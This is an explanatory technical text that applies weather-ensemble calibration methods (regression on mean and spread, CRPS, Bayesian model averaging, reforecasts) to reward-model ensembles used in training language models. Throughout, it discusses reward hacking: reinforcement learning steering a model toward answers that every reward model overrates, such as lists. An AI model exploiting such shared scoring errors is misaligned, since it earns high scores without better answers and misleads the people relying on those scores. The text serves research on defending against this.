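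Varying the models does not remove the need for varied human data. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, all the members learned from the same preferences, and pretraining them separately did not prevent the excess of lists. At any budget, some of the money is probably better spent on comparisons from new raters, or on answers that people can check against facts, than on another member.

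## How to fit the spread to observed errors

One can also use new human ratings to correct an existing ensemble without retraining its members. A formula fitted to past cases converts the members' average and spread into a better prediction with a more realistic uncertainty. Some recent AI weather models instead learn the right spread during training. Both approaches work when new cases resemble those used for fitting, but a language model trained to earn high scores may soon produce answers unlike those cases.

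### A forecast with a variable width

The crudest correction multiplies every spread by one number, much as the Canadian service multiplied its observation errors by 1.8. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, use a more flexible rule. In its simplest form, the corrected forecast is a normal distribution with

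mean = *a* + *b* × (ensemble mean)

variance = *c* + *d* × (ensemble variance)

The first line corrects the forecast itself. If an ensemble is always 2 degrees too warm, *a* is −2. If its more extreme forecasts tend to overshoot, *b* is below 1. The second line sets the width, and neither *c* nor *d* can be negative. A fuller version gives each member its own *b*, which is useful when the members come from different sources. In preliminary tests of several correction methods, ECMWF got the best results with this one for every quantity it tried.

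Gneiting and colleagues choose the numbers that give the best average score on recent forecasts. Their score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*t*) − *H*(*t* − *y*)]² d*t*

Here *F*(*t*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be *t* or lower, and *y* is the actual outcome. *H* is 0 when *t* is below *y* and 1 when it is above, which is the forecast of someone who already knew the outcome. The score adds up the squared difference between *F* and *H* over all *t*, so lower is better and zero is perfect. If a forecast gives a single value with no uncertainty, its CRPS is the absolute error.

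For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has an exact solution. With *z* = (*y* − μ)/σ,

CRPS = σ{*z*[2Φ(*z*) − 1] + 2φ(*z*) − 1/√π}

where φ is the standard normal curve and Φ the area under it to the left of *z*. Suppose one forecast has a σ of 0.1 and another a σ of 1, with the same mean. If the outcome equals the mean, the narrow forecast scores 0.02 and the wide one 0.23. If the outcome is two points away, they score 1.94 and 1.45. The narrow forecast gains 0.21 when it is exactly right and loses 0.49 when it is two points off, so over many cases the best σ depends on how large the errors usually are. Almeida and colleagues trained their weather ensemble with a version of the same score for a finite set of members.

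The usual statistical alternative, maximum likelihood, picks the values that make the past outcomes most probable. Its penalty grows with the square of *z*, so a few very bad misses can dominate the fit. In Gneiting and colleagues' temperature forecasts, maximum likelihood made the distributions too wide. Intervals meant to contain 66.7% of outcomes contained 72.7%, compared with 68.6% when they minimised the CRPS. Human ratings also include occasional extreme values, so the CRPS seems the safer choice for reward models.

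### What *c* and *d* reveal

In a perfect ensemble with very many members, *c* is 0 and *d* is 1. A large *c* means that substantial errors occur even when the members agree. If *d* is near zero, disagreement between members doesn't help identify the cases where large errors are more likely, so the best available estimate of the uncertainty is the same for every case.

If *d* is zero, a pessimistic safeguard's lower bound subtracts the same amount from every answer, so it picks the same answer as the plain mean. The correction could still make the safeguard stricter about accepting answers above a fixed limit, but by the same amount for every answer.

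A *d* near zero does not prove that an ensemble is useless, though. If every case is equally uncertain, even a perfect ensemble has a *d* of zero. Small ensembles also give noisy variance estimates, which lower the fitted *d* and raise *c*.

Near-copies among the members can also hide a real connection between spread and error. Gneiting and colleagues used a five-member ensemble for the Pacific Northwest that ran one weather model from five different analyses. Three of the analyses came from the same US centre, and in one 40-day period those three members' pressure forecasts had correlations of 0.93 to 0.97. The fitted *d* was negligible on most days. When a variant of the method that allowed no negative weights dropped two of the three near-copies and recomputed the spread from the remaining members, *d* was above zero on most days. Someone with several fine-tuned copies of each of three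 pretrained models could similarly try measuring the spread between the three groups' averages.

### Bayesian model averaging

Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, put a separate normal curve around each member's bias-corrected forecast and average the curves:

*p*(*y*) = *w*₁*g*₁(*y*) + … + *w*ₖ*g*ₖ(*y*)

Each *g* is a normal curve with standard deviation σ, and each weight *w* is the estimated probability that the member is the best of the group. The weights add up to 1. The variance of the combined forecast has two parts:

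total variance = variance between the members' forecasts + σ²

The ensemble's spread includes only the first part. It always leaves out σ², so it can rise and fall with the error and still be too small. With equal weights, the method leaves the members' disagreement roughly unchanged and adds a constant, whereas the regression can also give the disagreement less weight.

A member's weight depends on both its accuracy and how much new information it adds to the ensemble. In one 25-day period, the member with the third-smallest error of the five received a weight of only 0.03. Its forecasts had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with those of the two more accurate members, which came from the same centre, so it added almost no new information.

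Reward models that differ only in their random seed are interchangeable, because there is no reason to expect one to do better than another on new answers. Fraley, Raftery and Gneiting adapt the method to ensembles of such members in *Calibrating Multimodel Forecast Ensembles with Exchangeable and Missing Members*.

### Gains in weather forecasts

The two methods gave very similar results on two-day temperature forecasts in the Pacific Northwest in the spring of 2000. The range of a calibrated five-member ensemble should contain the truth in 66.7% of cases:

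| Forecast | Truth inside the interval | Average width | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 28.7% | 2.5°C | 2.07 |
| Each member corrected for bias | 31.1% | 2.4°C | 1.89 |
| Regression | 68.6% | 5.4°C | 1.61 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 66.9% | 5.3°C | 1.62 |

Removing each member's bias improved the score but left the ensemble far too narrow. For sea-level pressure, it pulled the members closer together, which lowered the share of outcomes inside the range from 53.9% to 40.7%. The full regression then raised the share to 65.9%.

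The regression can narrow the spread as well as widen it. In 28% of the pressure forecasts, its interval was narrower than the raw ensemble's range. For one airport in British Columbia, the members' forecasts ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars, and the corrected interval ran from 1007.3 to 1011.9.

Fitting the spread requires many past forecasts from the model now in use, and a new model has none. Weather centres can produce them by running the new model on past dates with known outcomes. Hagedorn, Hamill and Whitaker, in *Probabilistic Forecast Calibration Using ECMWF and GFS Ensemble Reforecasts. Part I*, used reruns of ECMWF's 2005 ensemble for the autumns of 1982 to 2001 and checked them at 439 North American weather stations. After correction, forecasts four to five days ahead scored as well as uncorrected one-day forecasts.

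Between 60% and 80% of that gain came from subtracting the average bias at each station. The improvements were largest in the mountains, where the model's smoothed terrain differed most from the real height of the stations. A single correction for the whole continent would probably have missed much of this gain. For reward models, this suggests fitting different kinds of answer separately where there are enough ratings.

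A US ensemble from 1998 had almost no skill before correction, but after correction it outperformed the newer, uncorrected ECMWF ensemble. Combining the two corrected ensembles worked slightly better still, so the older model had some information that the newer one lacked.

Wilks and Hamill, in *Comparison of Ensemble-MOS Methods Using GFS Reforecasts*, tested how much data such corrections need, using reruns of the same US model at 19 cities. Daily temperature forecasts trained on 15 or 25 years of data were as accurate about one day further ahead as those trained on one or two years. With one year of data (91 forecasts per fit), forecasts were usually better when the regression ignored the spread, because the extra term mostly fitted noise. A developer with a hundred rated answers should therefore probably estimate *a*, *b* and *c* and leave *d* for later.

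### A fit for five reward models

Suppose a developer collects 600 answers and has four people rate each one on a ten-point scale. The developer fits a straight line that predicts the average rating from the pooled score, 1 + 0.75 × (score), and uses it to convert every member's score. The developer then sorts the answers by spread and divides them into three groups of 200.

Individual raters vary around the true average with a standard deviation of 1 point. The mean of four ratings therefore contains noise with a variance of 0.25, which the developer subtracts from the squared errors:

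| Spread in the group | Squared error against the ratings | After removing noise | Typical error | Spread × 2.38 | Fitted *c* and *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 1.23 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 1.83 | 1.58 | 1.26 | 1.43 | 1.26 |

The spread-skill ratio is 0.46, so the ensemble is badly underdispersed. Multiplying every spread by 2.38 corrects the total variance, but it still gives too little uncertainty to the answers with the most agreement and too much to those with the least. The squared errors of all three groups lie on a straight line with *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 3. Real data would fit a line less closely, and a proper fit would minimise the CRPS over individual answers and be tested on separate prompts.

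In the example where five reward models scored an answer between 7.9 and 8.1 but it deserved a 5, the conversion lowers the mean score from 8 to 7. The converted spread is only 0.06, but the fitted standard deviation is √(0.5 + 3 × 0.06²), or about 0.71. With the correction, a lower bound of two standard deviations below the mean drops from 7.84 to about 5.6.

The correction helps a lot, mostly because *c* keeps the uncertainty well above zero even when the members agree perfectly. The bound is still too high. Under the fitted distribution, only about one answer in 400 should be this overrated, but a search for high scores will find such answers much more often.

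### Training an ensemble for the right spread

If training gave the ensemble the right spread, no later correction would be needed. NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 takes this approach. In training, it produces 16 forecasts for each example from different random inputs, and the model is adjusted to improve a score based on the CRPS of the whole set. *FourCastNet 3* reports that the spread-skill ratio of 50-member ensembles approaches 1, and that their rank histograms gradually flatten after an early shortage of spread.

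Google DeepMind's GenCast learns to turn random noise into a realistic weather map, given the two preceding maps. Training never involves calculating a spread, but different noise produces different forecasts. *GenCast* reports a spread-skill ratio that is usually close to 1, though the model's spread is mostly a little too wide.

GenCast's developers also made an ensemble from GraphCast, an earlier model that gives a single forecast. They applied the same disturbances to the starting state as for GenCast and added more to increase the spread, but the ensemble was still consistently too narrow. This is probably because GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, which is lowest for a blurred average of the possible outcomes rather than for any one of them. Typical reward model ensembles are more like this ensemble than like GenCast, because each member is trained to give the best single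 prediction.

Almeida and colleagues fine-tuned a single-forecast network into an ensemble. Its 49 members pair each of seven random versions of the starting state with each of seven random versions of the forecast model. At the starting time, the spread-skill ratio ranged from 0.43 for 500 hPa height to 0.68 for the north-south wind near the ground. The ratio averaged 0.96 over days 1 to 10, and between 0.92 and 0.97 for each of the six main variables. The ensemble's mean forecast was also 11% more accurate than the original network's.

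A further experiment suggests that a spread can be right on average without responding properly to a particular gap in knowledge. When Almeida and colleagues withheld data from the most influential satellite instrument, the variance due to the starting state rose by 66 to 84% over the first four days. The total variance changed by only −3 to +4%, because the starting state contributed so little of it. If the errors grew noticeably without the instrument, the spread barely reflected it.

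Reward models are harder to train for the right spread than weather models because outcomes are much scarcer. FourCastNet 3 was trained on about 324,000 hourly weather maps from 1980 to 2016, each with over a million points.

Preference data with one vote per pair is also unsuitable, because one vote can be used to score only the pooled probability. Two members that both predict 50% get the same score as two that predict 10% and 90%.

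The training score, like a test, must cover whatever the safeguard uses, such as the difference between two answers' scores. *FourCastNet 3* points out that shuffling the ensemble members separately at each point on the map would leave the ordinary CRPS unchanged but make every map physically impossible. The model's training therefore includes a second term for patterns across the map.

### Why rescaling cannot find a shared mistake

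Multiplying every spread by one factor has the same effect as raising *k*. Fitting that factor to observed errors gives evidence for choosing *k*, but it can't identify which answers benefit from an error the models share.

The regression also cannot detect when every member overrates a particular answer. It uses only the mean and the spread, so two answers that match on both get the same corrected score and uncertainty.

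Meteorologists distinguish between reliability and resolution. A forecast is reliable if events given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time, and it has good resolution if it separates cases where the event is likely from cases where it is not. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly reliable but has no resolution. An ensemble corrected with *d* = 0 is also reliable but lacks resolution.

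Wilks and Hamill found a case in which resolution mattered more than reliability. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Better reliability and better resolution both improve the score. For two-day forecasts of unusually cold nights, trained on one year of data, the least reliable method had the best Brier score because it gave high probabilities more often and so separated the cases better.

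The closest evidence from language models concerns multiple-choice questions. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (Akturk, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports the calibration error of Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned with LoRA, on difficult science questions. The error was 13.1% for one model and 10.1% for an ensemble of two. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores for the possible answers by one fitted number, reduced the single model's error to 4.4%. Fitting one number to observed errors can therefore improve reliability far more than adding another fine-tuned copy. The ensemble was not temperature-scaled, so this result does not show that a second copy is useless.

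Temperature scaling leaves the order of the possible answers unchanged, so the model gets the same questions right. To add information, Akturk and colleagues combined the model with a smaller one, fitting a separate weight for each, which reduced the calibration error to 3.9%. Compared with temperature scaling alone, adding a smaller model improved the log loss in all 24 combinations of models and question sets they tried. The largest improvements, 7 to 20%, came from pairing a Llama model with a Qwen model, but the smaller model in that pair was also bigger than the Llama model they compared it with. A different model can therefore add information that rescaling cannot, although most of the improvement in reliability comes from the scaling.

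### When a fit on ordinary answers still works

In the simplest case, a correction fitted to random answers still works on the winners of a search. In the earlier search through 100 candidates, a lower bound with *k* = 2 failed for 25% of winners, or 67% when the members' errors correlated at 0.8. The regression reduces both figures to about 2%.

The improvement comes from the slope *b*. In that calculation, true quality has a variance of 1 and the pooled error a variance of 0.3, so

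*b* = 1/(1 + 0.3) ≈ 0.77

If a winner scores 2.86 points above average, the regression predicts that it is really 2.2 points above average. A high score is partly luck, and we can estimate how much from the ratings of random answers. The estimate also applies to winners, because choosing an answer for its score does not change how good answers with that score usually are. When the errors correlate at 0.8, *b* is about 0.70, and the regression lowers high scores further.

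This argument holds only if the candidates come from the same source as the rated answers and the straight line continues up to the winner's score. The second condition becomes doubtful when the search is long. The best of 12,500 candidates, the largest number that Coste and colleagues tried, would typically score nearly four standard deviations above average. A sample of 600 rated answers probably contains none that high, so using the fit at that score would be extrapolation.

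Reinforcement learning breaks the first condition because it changes what the language model writes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that lists rose from 8% of replies to about half after such training. If every reward model overrates lists by 1 point, the average overestimate on replies from before training is 0.08 points, and the regression removes it. After training, the average overestimate is about 0.5 points, but the old correction still removes only 0.08.

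### Fresh ratings and better predictors

The natural solution is to refit regularly. Gneiting and colleagues recalculated their coefficients every day from the latest 40 days of available forecasts. With fewer than 30 days, the distributions were too narrow, and with more than 45, the forecasts slowly got worse, probably because the weather model's biases changed with the season. A developer could likewise pause reinforcement learning at intervals, have people rate a sample of the language model's current answers, and refit before continuing.

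Akturk and colleagues suggest that a few hundred labelled examples are enough to fit their two weights, but their results became unstable with about 60. Fitting *d* for a reward model ensemble may take more examples, because ratings are noisier than answer keys.

Reruns like those at the weather centres solve only half of this problem. If the reward models change, a developer can run the new ones on old answers and reuse the old ratings, but if the language model changes, its new answers need new ratings. Forecasts do not change how the atmosphere behaves, but training changes the language model in response to the reward models' scores, so each set of ratings starts to go out of date as soon as training resumes.

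Even a current fit may not change which answer wins. In the example with lists, a refit that only adjusts *a* would lower every score by 0.5. Lists would still score half a point too high and other replies would now score half a point too low, so the ranking would stay the same. The formula needs to know which answers are lists:

mean = *a* + *b* × (ensemble mean) + *g* × (1 for a list, 0 otherwise)

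With enough ratings, the fitted *g* would be about −1 and would remove the shared error directly. Hagedorn and colleagues similarly suggest that including soil moisture in the regression might improve temperature forecasts. But someone has to suspect the right feature before the fit can correct for it.

A more general proposal is to add a term for an answer's distance *D* from the training data, perhaps measured in the reward model's internal representation of the text:

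variance = *c* + *d* × (ensemble variance) + *e* × *D*²

Two answers with the same mean and spread could then have different uncertainties, so this term can improve resolution as well as reliability. *From Curiosity to Caution* uses a related idea, penalising untypical answers with a single reward model. Direct tests of a distance term or of repeated refitting in reward model ensembles are hard to find, so the case for both rests mainly on the weather results and reasoning.

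The developer would have to estimate *e* from rated answers that include unusual ones, because a fit on ordinary answers is a poor guide to answers far from them. The term would also penalise answers that are unusual because they are excellent. It would probably have missed the lists, because each one looked much like others in the training data and only their number was new.
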